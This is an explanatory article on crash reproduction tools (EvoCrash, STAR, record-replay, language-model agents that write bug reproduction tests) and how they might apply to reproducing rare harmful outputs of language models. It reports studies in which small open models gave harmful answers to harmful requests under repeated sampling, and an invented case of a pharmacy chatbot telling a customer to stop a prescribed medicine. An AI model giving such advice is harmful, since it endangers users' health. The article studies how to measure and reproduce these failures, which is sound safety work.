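# Reproducing rare harmful outputs of AI models from field reports: search-based crash reproduction and symbolic execution applied to neural networks

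## Reproducing a reported failure: software crashes and model outputs

Crash reproduction means building an input or a test that makes a program fail again in the way a report describes. Programmers do this at the start of debugging, mostly by hand. Software engineering researchers have built tools that automate part of the work. EvoCrash generates candidate tests by simulated evolution, and STAR works backward through the source code using logical formulas. Both need little more than the program and the error printout in a bug report.

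Companies that deploy AI models also receive field reports, which are accounts of failures in real use. For example, a user might post a screenshot of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, and staff then have to find out whether the model will do it again, how often, and what triggers it. Crash reproduction tools offer a well-developed method for a roughly similar task. But they assume that a program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input and that somebody can read its code, and both assumptions hold less well for language models.

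### Why developers reproduce before they fix

In *Reproducing Problems*, a set of lecture slides on debugging, Zeller gives two reasons to start by reproducing the problem. A programmer who cannot make a problem happen cannot observe it or learn anything new about it. The programmer also cannot tell whether a fix has worked, since the failure might not have recurred even without the fix.

Reproducing a crash can take much longer than fixing it. *ReCrash* (Artzi, Kim and Ernst, 2008) gives an example from Eclipse, a programming environment. A user reported a crash on the morning of 27 January 2003 and included the error printout. Within forty minutes, a developer had asked for the build, the Java version and a test case. The user sent version details the next day but could not make the crash happen again. The developer wrote at 4:33 a.m. on 29 January that they had reproduced the crash, and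 at 4:37 that they had fixed it. This is a single case, picked for its contrast, so it doesn't show how long the two steps take on average.

Zeller's other reason is to check the fix. The standard way to do this in industry is with a bug reproduction test, which fails while the bug is present and passes once it is gone. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google engineers who review fixes written by the company's AI repair system strongly prefer fixes that come with such a test. Bug reports rarely contain one. In an earlier study, *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent tried to generate the tests from 80 reports that people had filed inside Google. It produced a plausible test for 28% of the bugs, compared with 10% for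 an older technique.

Reproducing a failure is hard because so much can count as input. Zeller's working principle is that the input determines the execution, provided "input" covers everything that reaches the program, including data files, keystrokes, network messages, random numbers, the operating system's responses, and the order in which parallel threads take turns. If a developer recreates all of this input, the failure must return. Developers can usually recreate the random numbers by saving the seed, the starting number from which most programs compute them.

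### Recording every run, or working from what is left

*STAR* (Chen and Kim, 2014) divides automated techniques for reproducing crashes into two families. Record-replay techniques monitor the program while it runs, so they have already collected evidence when it crashes. Post-failure techniques start only after the crash and use whatever evidence it left behind.

Artzi and colleagues' own tool, ReCrash, is a form of record-replay that saves only parts of a run. Each time the program calls a method (a named block of code), ReCrash copies the values passed to it onto a "shadow stack", and it drops the copy when the method finishes normally. If the program crashes, ReCrash writes the shadow stack to a file and generates a small test for each unfinished method that calls it with the saved values. Artzi and colleagues measured a slowdown of 13% to 64%. A lighter mode starts monitoring only after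 a crash, and only the methods involved in it. This reduces the slowdown to at most 1.7%, but the failure has to happen twice, so the mode is a poor choice when a single occurrence can injure someone.

Mozilla's rr tool records enough to repeat an entire run. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains that because processors are mostly deterministic, rr only needs to log what passes between the program and the operating system kernel, along with the timing of interruptions, and feed the same things back during replay. Programs that do little in parallel take less than twice as long to run under rr. Heavily parallel programs slow down much more, because rr runs only one thread at a time.

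Besides slowing the program, recording takes up storage. Zeller calculates that a web server receiving ten requests a second, at ten kilobytes each, would fill about eight gigabytes of log a day. The log also contains whatever the users typed. In *Search-Based Crash Reproduction and Its Impact on Debugging*, the paper that presents EvoCrash in full, Soltani, Panichella and van Deursen (2020) name privacy and overhead as the practical limits of recording.

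Post-failure techniques avoid both drawbacks but have less information to work with. They use log files, the error printout and sometimes a core dump, which is a copy of the program's memory at the moment of the crash. Chen and Kim point out that few applications produce and send core dumps, so STAR uses only the printout. According to Artzi and colleagues, a crash leaves behind effects and final values, but reproducing it requires the initial values. Some crashes also depend on things that no printout contains. STAR built no useful reproduction for 30 of 52 crashes, and Chen and Kim attributed 11 of those 30 to the program's surroundings, such as files and network connections, and 5 to parallel or otherwise non-deterministic execution. Chatbots also normally depend on their surroundings and run non-deterministically.

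*SymCrash* (Cao, Zhang and Ding, 2014) combines the two families. It records only the functions whose results an automated solver cannot work out afterwards, and it reproduced 13 failures in six real programs.

### What a stack trace contains

The printout in question is the stack trace. When a Java program hits an error, it creates an object that holds, in the words of the Java documentation's *Module java.base*, "a snapshot of the execution stack", the list of methods then in progress. Chen and Kim illustrate STAR with a small made-up class, `ComponentImpl`. Here is one of its crashes, with an equally made-up caller added as the last line:

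```
NullPointerException
    at ComponentImpl.createColor(ComponentImpl.java:20)
    at ChartWindow.redraw(ChartWindow.java:88)
```

The top line gives the type of error. A `NullPointerException` means that the program tried to use an object through a reference that pointed to nothing. Each line below it is a frame, which gives the class, name, source file and line number of a method that was still running. The upper frame shows that the error occurred at line 20, in `createColor`. The lower frame shows that `redraw` had called `createColor` from line 88 of its own file and was waiting for the result. A longer trace continues down to the method that started first.

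The trace doesn't show the two conditions that led to the crash. In the source code, `createColor` receives a number, `colorID`. If the number is above zero, the method makes a color from it; otherwise it uses a stored default color. Line 20 then uses the result. So the crash requires a `colorID` of zero or less and a default color that nobody has set. The real mistake may be in another method, which should have set the default and had finished running long before the crash. Soltani and colleagues point out that, in general, the root cause can be in any frame of the trace or outside it.

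### Language models, agents and elicitation probability

A language model has no source code of this kind. Its developer trains a neural network on very large amounts of text, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts text well. Engineers write the program that runs the network, but nobody writes the rules it uses to answer a question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the inner workings of such models remain poorly understood.

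The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token in its Claude models is roughly 3.5 English characters. Everything the model reads before it answers is its context. In a chatbot, the context normally starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the company that runs the service and is usually hidden from users. Next come the earlier turns of the conversation and any documents the software has looked up, followed by the latest message.

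The answer comes one token at a time. For every possible next token *i* the network computes a score *z*ᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / T)

It then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats. T is the temperature. If two tokens' scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring one is about 7 times as likely to be drawn at T = 1 and about 55 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 1. Because later tokens depend on earlier ones, one unlikely token early on can change the rest of the answer.

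Setting the temperature to zero may not remove the chance, since Anthropic warns that identical inputs may give different outputs even then. Some services no longer offer the setting. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores it, according to OpenRouter (2026), a company that passes its customers' requests on to many models.

Many deployed models also take actions. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as shell commands or file edits, carries them out through tools, and reads the results. Cheng and colleagues describe a repair agent at Google that can search code, open a file, edit it, run tests or declare the job finished. At each step, the model reads the history so far and produces a short piece of reasoning and one tool call. The software appends both to the history, along with the tool's response, so a misjudgment at step 3 is part of the context at step 4.

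With random sampling, "does this input cause the failure?" no longer has a yes-or-no answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, replace it with a number. Let *x* be the input, here the whole context, and *o* one output that the model samples from it. Let B be a failure check, which is a rule, a piece of code or a judge model that returns 1 when the output shows the behavior in question and 0 when it does not. The elicitation probability is

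p(*x*) = E[B(*o*)], with *o* sampled from the model's outputs for *x*,

or, in words, the probability that this input makes the model produce this kind of output in one run. It belongs to a particular model with particular sampling settings.

Jones and colleagues found that many queries have elicitation probabilities below 0.01 but above zero. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), who call the same quantity query-risk, studied even rarer outputs. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five openly available models of modest size. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the likeliest token. Over 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. The failure check must be very accurate with this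 many samples, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would by itself produce a "hit" on about 63% of requests. Even so, a single harmless answer is weak evidence that a model never gives a harmful one.

### A crash and a chatbot report side by side

The running example is an invented case. An online pharmacy has built a support chatbot on a language model it rents from an AI company. A customer spends most of an hour asking the chatbot about a delayed delivery, a billing error and, toward the end, some dizziness. After about forty messages, the chatbot tells the customer to stop taking a prescribed blood pressure medicine. The customer sends the pharmacy a screenshot of the last three messages.

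| | The Java crash | The chatbot report |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | The program used a missing object and stopped with an error | The model gave dangerous advice in fluent prose; the software ran normally |
| Where | Line 20 of `ComponentImpl.java` | No line of code corresponds to the advice |
| What trace remains | The error type and the chain of unfinished methods | A picture of three messages, and a conversation log if the pharmacy kept one |
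| Same input, same result? | Yes, once the tester has also recreated the missing default color | Not reliably; the advice may appear in only a small fraction of runs |
| Who can inspect the code | Anyone with the source | The pharmacy can read its system prompt and its own software; the AI company holds the weights but cannot read them as instructions |

Suppose the pharmacy did keep the log and can restore the context exactly, and the elicitation probability there is 1 in 10,000. If the staff run the chatbot 100 times on that context, they have about a 1% chance of seeing the advice again, so failing to reproduce it would be almost no evidence against the report. Yet over 50,000 conversations with the same risk, the pharmacy should expect about five customers to get the advice. Reproducing a model failure therefore has to mean finding an input and setting in which the failure recurs at a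 measured rate.

Without the log, the failure is much harder to reproduce. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a query can shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and here about thirty-seven messages are missing. Keeping the log would have barely slowed the system and used little storage. By Anthropic's rough figure, a conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 350 kilobytes of text. But keeping it raises a privacy concern, because the text includes a customer's symptoms and prescriptions.

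Treating the screenshot as a crash report first requires deciding what to reproduce. An error type and a line number give an exact target, but "told a user to stop taking medicine" could cover a flat order, a hedged suggestion or an accurate repetition of what the customer's doctor had said. EvoCrash can measure how close a failing candidate came to the right line of code, but it is unclear what would count as a near miss for a piece of advice. Model outputs also vary by chance, so a candidate that fails to reproduce the advice in twenty runs may still be better than one that succeeds once. STAR works backward through the source code from a missing object on line 20 to a condition on `colorID`. It is also unclear whether anyone could work backward in the same way from a sentence, through billions of weights, to the conversations that produce it.

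## Evolutionary search from a stack trace: EvoCrash

EvoCrash treats crash reproduction as a search problem. There are too many possible tests to try them all, so it runs some, measures how close each came to the reported crash, and builds new tests from the closest ones. Soltani and colleagues built EvoCrash on EvoSuite, a program that evolves Java tests to execute as much of a class as possible. They kept EvoSuite's machinery for writing and running tests but changed the goal to finding a single test that triggers the reported crash.

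### The guided genetic algorithm

EvoCrash first splits the stack trace into the exception type and the list of frames. The user chooses a target frame, normally a line in their own system (*Search-based Crash Reproduction using Behavioral Model Seeding*, 2019). If the user chooses frame 2, EvoCrash has to find a test whose crash matches the first two frames of the report. In the `ComponentImpl` crash, targeting frame 1 requires a test that runs `createColor` directly. Targeting frame 2 is harder because the test has to run `redraw` and get it to call `createColor` in the wrong state.

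A candidate test is a short list of statements that create objects, set values and call methods. For a real crash in Apache Ant, a tool for building Java programs, EvoCrash produced this one:

```
Symlink symlink0 = new Symlink();
symlink0.setLink("");
symlink0.delete();
```

The search starts with 50 random tests. A purely random test would rarely reach the code that crashed, so EvoCrash makes each one call at least one "crash method", a method from the stack trace. It picks a random length for the test and fills the positions one by one. The chance of inserting a crash method starts low and rises to certainty at the last position. If the crash method is private, a test cannot call it directly, so EvoCrash inserts a public method that calls it. When a call needs an object as an argument, EvoCrash reuses one from earlier in the test, passes null (no object at all) or creates a random new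 one, each with probability 1/3. Passing null so often probably helps a good deal, since 74% of the crashes in the main evaluation were `NullPointerException`s.

EvoCrash then runs all the tests, scores them, and selects pairs of parents for the next generation. With probability 0.75 it applies crossover, which cuts both parents at the same relative point and swaps the tails. If the cut falls halfway, a parent with 4 statements and a parent with 10 produce one child with the first 2 statements of the short test and the last 5 of the long one. The child may use an object that it never creates, so a repair step adds the missing statements. If crossover leaves a child without any crash method, EvoCrash replaces it with a copy of the parent.

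EvoCrash then mutates each statement in a test of *n* statements with probability 1/*n*, by deleting it, changing it or inserting a new call beside it. If the test loses its last crash method, EvoCrash keeps mutating it until it contains one again. Soltani and colleagues use "guided" to refer to this safeguard, the earlier one and the starting population.

Finally, EvoCrash pools the old tests with the new ones and keeps the 50 with the best scores. It repeats the cycle until a test scores zero, which means it has reproduced the crash, or until ten minutes have passed. A successful test usually contains code unrelated to the crash, so EvoCrash removes statements that don't affect the score, then shortens the remaining numbers and strings.

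EvoCrash also inherits EvoSuite's mocks, which are stand-ins for the clock, the network and the file system. These let a test open a file that doesn't exist, but they can't supply the right contents, so EvoCrash can't reproduce a crash that depends on a particular configuration file.

### The fitness function

EvoCrash's search depends on scoring tests that have not yet reproduced the crash. The score is the sum of three distances, each of which is zero when the test reproduces the corresponding part of the crash.

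The line distance, *d*_line, measures how far the test was from executing the line that crashed. It has two parts. The approach level counts the conditions between the one the test failed and the target line. The branch distance measures how far the test was from passing the condition it failed. Suppose the target line sits inside `if (size > 0)` and, within that, `if (index == 10)`. A test that fails the outer condition has an approach level of 1. A test that passes it with an index of 7 has an approach level of 0 and a branch distance of 3. With an index of 9, the branch distance falls to 1. The search therefore ranks 9 above 7, although neither reaches the line.

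The exception distance, *d*_exc, is 0 if the test throws the right type of exception and 1 if it does not.

The trace distance, *d*_trace, compares the two stack traces. For each frame in the report, EvoCrash finds the most similar frame in the test's own trace and measures the difference:

diff = 3, if the classes differ
diff = 2, if the classes match but the methods differ
diff = φ(gap between the line numbers), if both match

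It then adds up these differences over all the frames in the report. An earlier version compared frames position by position, which penalized a test heavily when the right frame appeared one place too high or too low.

The function φ squeezes any distance into the range from 0 to 1:

φ(*x*) = *x* / (*x* + 1)

A gap of one line becomes 0.5, for example, and a gap of nine lines becomes 0.9. Without this step, a long stack trace could outweigh everything else. The full score of a test *t* is

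*f*(*t*) = *w*₁ · φ(*d*_line) + *w*₂ · *d*_exc + *w*₃ · φ(*d*_trace)

and lower is better. Soltani and colleagues use the weights 3, 2 and 1.

They justify the weights with three imaginary tests. Test *t*₁ misses the line and throws the wrong exception. Test *t*₂ reaches the line but also throws the wrong exception. Test *t*₃ reaches the line and throws the right exception, so it is clearly the closest, although its stack trace is the least similar to the report. The last three columns give the scores under three choices of (*w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃).

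| Test | *d*_line | *d*_exc | *d*_trace | (0.05, 0.05, 1) | (0.01, 1, 0.01) | (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *t*₁ | 0.14 | 1 | 2 | 0.723 | 1.0079 | 3.04 |
| *t*₂ | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.850 | 1.0080 | 2.80 |
| *t*₃ | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.833 | 0.0083 | 0.83 |

If the trace has the largest weight, *t*₁ ranks first, and the search will breed from a test that never reached the line. (The published example gives φ(5) as 0.86 instead of 0.83 and so ranks *t*₃ last. With the correct value, *t*₂ is last, but *t*₁ is still first.) If the exception has the largest weight, *t*₃ correctly ranks first, but *t*₁ wrongly ranks just ahead of *t*₂. The order is right only when the line outweighs the exception and the exception outweighs the trace. Soltani and colleagues write this as *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ + *w*₃ and *w*₂ ≥ *w*₃.

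The weights don't quite guarantee the order by themselves. Take a fourth test with the same line and trace distances as *t*₁, but which happens to throw the right type of exception in the wrong place. It scores 0.37 + 0 + 0.67 = 1.04 and beats *t*₂, which did reach the line. A restatement of the formula by Soltani, Derakhshanfar and colleagues (2020), in *A benchmark-based evaluation of search-based crash reproduction*, closes this gap. A test that misses the line gets the maximum penalty for the exception and the trace, whatever it throws. A test that reaches the line without the right exception gets the maximum penalty for the trace. The scores then fall into clear bands:

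- above 3, up to 6: the test has not reached the line
- exactly 3: it has reached the line but not thrown the right exception there
- between 0 and 1: it has thrown the right exception there, but the stack traces differ
- 0: it has reproduced the crash

The drop from 3 to 1 is a weakness because the exception distance has no intermediate values. In `ComponentImpl`, every test that calls `createColor` reaches line 20, so a `colorID` of 500 and a `colorID` of 1 both score 3. The search has to find a value of zero or less by chance, which happens quickly when it only has to find a single number.

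It takes much longer in ACC-104, a real crash in Apache Commons Collections, a library of data structures. To trigger it, a test has to add objects to a buffer, remove the last one, add some more, and then remove one that isn't the last. A test that gets three of these steps right scores the same as one that gets none right, provided both reach the line. EvoCrash reproduced the crash in 42 of 50 runs. In those runs, it reached the line after about five seconds and needed around five minutes to get the exception. In the eight failed runs, the score also dropped to 3 within seconds but stayed there until time ran out.

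### Results on 54 crashes

The main evaluation used 54 crashes from six open-source Java projects. Soltani and colleagues first compared EvoCrash with plain EvoSuite to see whether a good test generator would reproduce the crashes without EvoCrash's guidance. They ran both tools 15 times per crash, with ten minutes per run. EvoCrash reproduced 46 crashes (85%) and EvoSuite reproduced 18 (33%).

The second figure leaves out crashes that EvoSuite reproduced in fewer than 8 of its 15 runs. According to the paper's table of results, EvoSuite reproduced 36 of the 54 crashes (67%) at least once, while EvoCrash's total is 46 with or without that threshold. So the guidance improved reliability more than it extended the range of crashes that the search could reproduce at all. Reliability still matters a lot to a developer who wants an answer from a single run.

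The comparison with STAR and two other tools is weaker. MuCrash alters a project's existing tests until one triggers the crash, so it depends on how good those tests are. JCHARMING removes code that is irrelevant to the crash, then uses model checking to systematically explore the states the program can reach. Soltani and colleagues report that EvoCrash reproduced 23% more crashes than STAR, 17% more than MuCrash and 25% more than JCHARMING. None of the three tools was publicly available, so they took those tools' results from published papers. The comparisons with MuCrash and JCHARMING each covered only about a dozen shared crashes.

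Oliver, Homer and colleagues (2021) reran an earlier study of EvoCrash in *A Partial Reproduction of A Guided Genetic Algorithm for Automated Crash Reproduction*. The earlier study had reported 41 of 50 crashes reproduced, and they reproduced the same 41 and two more. EvoCrash had reproduced one of the two in 94% of the original runs, so its listing as a failure was probably a clerical error. The original study's version of EvoCrash had reproduced the other, ACC-104, in only 4 of 50 runs, which was counted as a failure. Oliver and colleagues count any success, reasoning that the question was whether EvoCrash could reproduce the crash.

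Oliver and colleagues were less convinced by the choice of crashes. They tried seven that the original study had left out, although the makers of JCHARMING had used them. EvoCrash reproduced three of these, while JCHARMING had reproduced five, two of them only partially. Each tool had now reproduced 11 (73%) of the 15 crashes tried with both. Soltani and colleagues later gave reasons for leaving out some of JCHARMING's crashes, such as being unable to find the version of the program that had crashed. These reasons seem fair, but the claim that EvoCrash beats JCHARMING no longer has much support. The two papers also disagree about one crash, DnsJava-38, which EvoCrash reproduced in 85% of runs for Soltani and colleagues and in none of 50 for Oliver and colleagues. Neither paper explains this, but the versions of the tool or the target frames may have differed.

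### Do the tests help people fix bugs?

Reproducing a crash is useful only if it helps someone repair the program. Soltani and colleagues gave 35 master's students two debugging tasks, each limited to 45 minutes. Every student had an EvoCrash test for one task and only the stack trace for the other.

On the first bug, 10 of 18 students with the test wrote a correct fix, compared with 3 of 17 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). On the second bug, 8 of 17 students with the test and 6 of 17 without it wrote a correct fix, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.30). Soltani and colleagues had judged beforehand that the second test would be less useful, because it did not show where the bad value came from. They report 21% more fixes and 15% less time with the test, averaged over both tasks.

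The median times fell by more than that, from 26 to 18 minutes on the first bug and from 45 to 34 on the second. Since 45 minutes was the limit, at least half of the students without a test on the second bug seem to have run out of time. The tests did not significantly help students locate the defect. Perhaps their main benefit was that students could check whether a fix worked, but the experiment wasn't designed to separate this from help with locating the defect.

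### JCrashPack: larger programs

Most of the 54 crashes came from small libraries. To test EvoCrash on larger software, Soltani, Derakhshanfar and colleagues assembled JCrashPack, a benchmark of 200 crashes. It includes 51 from XWiki, a company wiki system, and 76 from Elasticsearch, a search engine. They ran EvoCrash ten times on each frame of each trace, with a budget equivalent to about 15 minutes per run.

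EvoCrash reproduced 87 of the 200 crashes (43.5%) in a majority of runs, and 96 at least once. A crash counted as reproduced if EvoCrash reproduced at least one frame of its stack trace, and for 39 of the 87 it reproduced only the first frame. In total, it reproduced 171 of 1,859 frames. The rate was 36.9% for frames from the libraries, 7.5% for XWiki and 3% for Elasticsearch.

The team then examined 1,653 frames that EvoCrash had never reproduced. In half of them, it could not generate suitable input data. Elasticsearch, for instance, expects input that looks like a web request, and random strings and numbers almost never do. Oliver and colleagues found the same problem with date formats, which kept EvoCrash from reproducing three crashes from another library. Most of the other obstacles are specific to Java. In 15% of the frames the target was an abstract class, which a test cannot create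 directly, and in 9% it was a class without a name. Only 3% failed because of files, networks or other parts of the program's environment, although many more might have if the search had got far enough to need them.

The score sometimes led the search toward tests that didn't reproduce the crash. On one Elasticsearch crash, EvoCrash found tests that reached the right line but threw the right type of exception a few lines further on. These tests improved the score, so the search settled around them, and only 4 of 10 runs got past them. The other runs were stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

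### Seeding, and splitting the score

One remedy is to start the search from more realistic objects. *Botsing, a Search-based Crash Reproduction Framework for Java* (Derakhshanfar, Devroey and colleagues, 2020) describes a successor to EvoCrash that can do this in two ways. One is test seeding, which runs the project's existing tests and keeps the objects they create in a pool for the search to draw from.

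In behavioral model seeding, Botsing learns how programmers normally use each class from sequences of method calls, which it collects from the source code and from running the existing tests. It combines these sequences into a transition system, a diagram in which each arrow is a method call and each path is a plausible order of calls. For a list, one path might be to add an item, get the size and then remove the item. Botsing picks paths that differ from each other as much as possible, turns them into objects and adds these to the pool. Because these objects have been through realistic sequences of calls, they are more likely to be in the kind of state a crash requires.

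Model seeding only slightly increased the number of crashes Botsing reproduced, from 66 without seeding to 70, out of 124 JCrashPack crashes with 30 runs each. The gain may be small because normal usage doesn't help much in reproducing crashes that come from abnormal usage, but the paper doesn't test this. Three companies and organizations tried Botsing on their own crashes, and it reproduced between 20% and 30% of them.

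Another remedy is to treat the three distances as separate objectives instead of adding them together, as Soltani (2020) does in a doctoral thesis, *Exploring means to facilitate software debugging*. One test "dominates" another only if it is at least as good on all three distances and better on at least one. None of the three tests in the worked example dominates any other, because *t*₁ has the best trace, *t*₃ has the right exception, and *t*₂ beats *t*₁ on the line and *t*₃ on the trace. The weighted sum would strongly favor *t*₃, but with separate objectives all three have the same chance of surviving, so the population stays more varied and is less likely to collect around a dead end. The goal doesn't change, because a test that reproduces the crash scores zero on all three distances and dominates every test that does not.

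Soltani compared the versions on 33 crashes, with 15 runs per frame. Separate objectives reproduced 22 crashes, the weighted sum 21, and a plain sum without weights or penalties 20. Separate objectives reproduced one XWiki crash in all 15 runs, while neither sum reproduced it in any. Another difficult crash took an average of 26 seconds with separate objectives, 47 with the weighted sum and 249 with the plain sum. Easy crashes took a second or two longer with separate objectives, because that version compares every test with every other. Soltani recommends separate objectives. This seems reasonable when the possible loss is a few seconds, though reproducing one more crash out of 33 than the weighted sum isn't strong evidence.

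### Language-model agents that write the test

Neither remedy solves the problem of input data. Language models should do better, because their training data contains huge numbers of web requests, date strings and configuration files. They can also use the rest of the bug report, which EvoCrash does not use. Before language models, tools that worked from written descriptions covered only narrow groups of bugs, such as those in Android apps, according to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025). The agent that Google tried on its internal bug reports is one of the newer tools that use language models.

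Researchers usually measure such tools on SWT-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects. The tool gets the report and the faulty code and has to write a test that reproduces the bug. Early systems prompted a model for a test more or less directly. One of them, AssertFlip, first has the model write a test that passes on the faulty program, which is easier for models, and then reverses the check so that the test fails.

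Recent systems work in stages and run their own tests. In *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent finds the suspicious code, works out the cause, plans a test, and then writes, runs and revises it. The agent reproduced 58.4% of the reports in SWT-bench Lite and 70.3% in SWT-bench Verified, a hand-checked set, at an average cost of $0.14 per report. These results come from GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, so today's stronger models would probably do better.

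One of the reports concerns Django, a framework for building websites. When Django saved a message with an empty text field and loaded it again, the field came back as "no value" instead of "empty text". This throws no exception, so EvoCrash would have no stack trace to work from. The agent had to infer the correct behavior from the report's prose, and it wrote a test that saves such a message, loads it and checks that the field is still empty text.

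The success rates are not comparable with EvoCrash's 43.5% on JCrashPack because the programming language and the bugs are different, and the written reports often contain steps to follow. The projects are also public, so the models may have been trained on some of the fixes. The benchmark checks each test against the developers' fix, but a new report has no fix yet, so someone has to judge whether a failing test fails for the right reason.

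Agents have also made progress on reproducing security bugs. Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, tested a system called CVE-Genie on 841 entries from the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. It reproduced 428 of them (51%) at an average cost of $2.77. In an earlier project cited in the paper, 43 people with security expertise spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities by hand, or about ten hours each. CVE-Genie divides the work among several agents, some of which check the output of others. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, did not complete the full task for any entry.

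The lowest recent figures are for software that runs AI agents. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) deals with bugs in the harness, the ordinary code that connects a language model to its tools and keeps track of its work. The system reproduced at most 28% of these bugs, 11 to 28 percentage points more than two general-purpose tools. Across all its runs it reproduced 75 different bugs, and a manual check confirmed that 74 of the tests showed the reported failure. Unlike the pharmacy chatbot's advice, a harness bug comes from faulty lines of code that a developer can find and correct.

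## Backward symbolic execution from a stack trace: STAR

EvoCrash runs many candidate tests and keeps the ones that come closest to the crash. STAR instead works out from the source code what must be true for the crash to happen, then builds a test that meets those conditions. It finds the conditions by symbolic execution, which means running a program on symbols rather than concrete values.

### Running a program on symbols

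*Symbolic Execution and Program Testing* (King, 1976) starts with a procedure that adds three numbers. It returns 9 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5. When the inputs are the symbols α₁, α₂ and α₃, it returns α₁ + α₂ + α₃, so one symbolic run covers every possible input.

Branches complicate this, because a symbol may or may not be greater than zero. The tool follows both sides of the branch and records what the input must satisfy on each. King calls this record the path condition. The short example below is adapted from *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2016). Its last line stops the program with an error if `x` and `y` are equal.

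```
int x = 1, y = 0;
if (a != 0) {
    y = 3 + x;
    if (b == 0) x = 2 * (a + b);
}
assert(x != y);
```

With symbols for the inputs *a* and *b*, the code has three paths:

- If *a* = 0, then *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, so there is no error.
- If *a* ≠ 0 and *b* ≠ 0, then *x* = 1 and *y* = 4, so there is no error.
- If *a* ≠ 0 and *b* = 0, then *x* = 2(*a* + *b*) and *y* = 4, so there is an error when 2(*a* + *b*) = 4.

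The tool passes the last set of conditions to a constraint solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of formulas or shows that none exist. The solver returns *a* = 2 and *b* = 0. Random testing would be very unlikely to find this pair, since each input can take about four billion values.

### Why running forward explodes

Each independent branch doubles the number of paths, so a program with *n* such branches can have up to 2ⁿ paths (Bailey and Nicholas, *Symbolic Execution in Practice*, 2025). Thirty branches allow more than a billion. In a loop, every pass can add another branch, and if the input decides when the loop stops, the number of paths may be unlimited. Tools therefore cap the number of passes and miss any bug that needs more.

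The problem is somewhat smaller than the worst case suggests, because many combinations of branches contradict each other. *Symbolic Execution For Software Testing* reports experiments on medium-sized programs in which often fewer than 20% of the input-dependent branches could go both ways. But at that rate, a run that meets 150 input-dependent branches would still have up to 30 that could go both ways.

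Most of these paths are irrelevant to a given crash. Another method in `ComponentImpl`, `checkValidity`, loops over a component's parts and prints a warning for each invalid one. It then throws an exception if the component's length and width differ. With twenty parts, a forward search could face about a million combinations of valid and invalid parts. A backward search starts from the exception, which depends only on whether length and width differ. The loop changes neither value, so the search can skip it.

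Going backward is also difficult because it requires knowing which methods call which, and one method may have many callers, as Baldoni and colleagues note. The tool in *Reactive Bottom-Up Testing* (2025) looks for possible crashes that nobody has reported, so it has to trace the chains of calls leading to a function and use a solver to check whether each caller could pass in the values that cause the crash. STAR instead starts from a stack trace, which lists the callers.

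### From the bug report to a starting condition

STAR first searches the bug report for a stack trace and notes the program's version. The version matters because line numbers change as developers edit the code. Chen and Kim discarded some reports whose traces pointed to lines where the named methods did not exist, mostly because the user had given the wrong version.

The second phase turns the error type and the line into an initial crash condition, a formula that must hold at the moment of the crash. STAR supports three kinds of exception:

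- For a `NullPointerException`, the condition is that the variable in use at that line is null. If the line uses two objects, STAR tries each in turn.
- For an array index error, the condition is that the index is below zero or at least as large as the array's length.
- For an exception that the program throws deliberately, the condition is simply "true", because reaching the line is enough.

Other kinds are harder. Whether a `FileNotFoundException` occurs depends on the disk, for example, so no formula about the program's own variables describes it.

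### Working the createColor crash by hand

The third phase moves this condition backward through the code. At each instruction, STAR computes a weakest precondition, the least demanding condition before the instruction that guarantees the required condition after it. For an assignment, STAR replaces the variable in the condition with the expression assigned to it. If *y* > 5 must hold after `y = x + 1`, then *x* + 1 > 5, or *x* > 4, must hold before it. When STAR passes backward through a branch, it adds the condition under which the program takes that branch.

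These are the lines of `createColor` that matter here, slightly condensed:

```
11     Color color = new Color(colorID);
12-13  if (m_doLogging) m_logger.log(color);
16-17  if (colorID > 0) createdColor = color;    // branch A
18-19  else createdColor = m_defaultColor;       // branch B
20     createdColor.initialize();                // the crash
```

The crash is a `NullPointerException` at line 20, so the initial condition is that `createdColor` is null. The table shows this condition traced backward through both branches.

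| Going back past | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Line 20 | `createdColor` is null | `createdColor` is null |
| Line 17 or 19 | `color` is null | `m_defaultColor` is null |
| The test at line 16 | ...and `colorID` > 0 | ...and `colorID` ≤ 0 |
| Line 11 | A newly created object is null, which is impossible | No change |

In Java, `new` never returns null, so the solver rejects branch A. Branch B leaves the precondition:

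`colorID` ≤ 0 and `m_defaultColor` = null

The logging lines don't affect the crash being reproduced, but they double the number of paths to analyze from two to four, because each of the two branches can run with logging on or off. With logging off, the path gets the extra condition that `m_doLogging` is false. With logging on, it gets the conditions that `m_doLogging` is true and `m_logger` is not null, since a null `m_logger` would have crashed the program earlier, at line 13.

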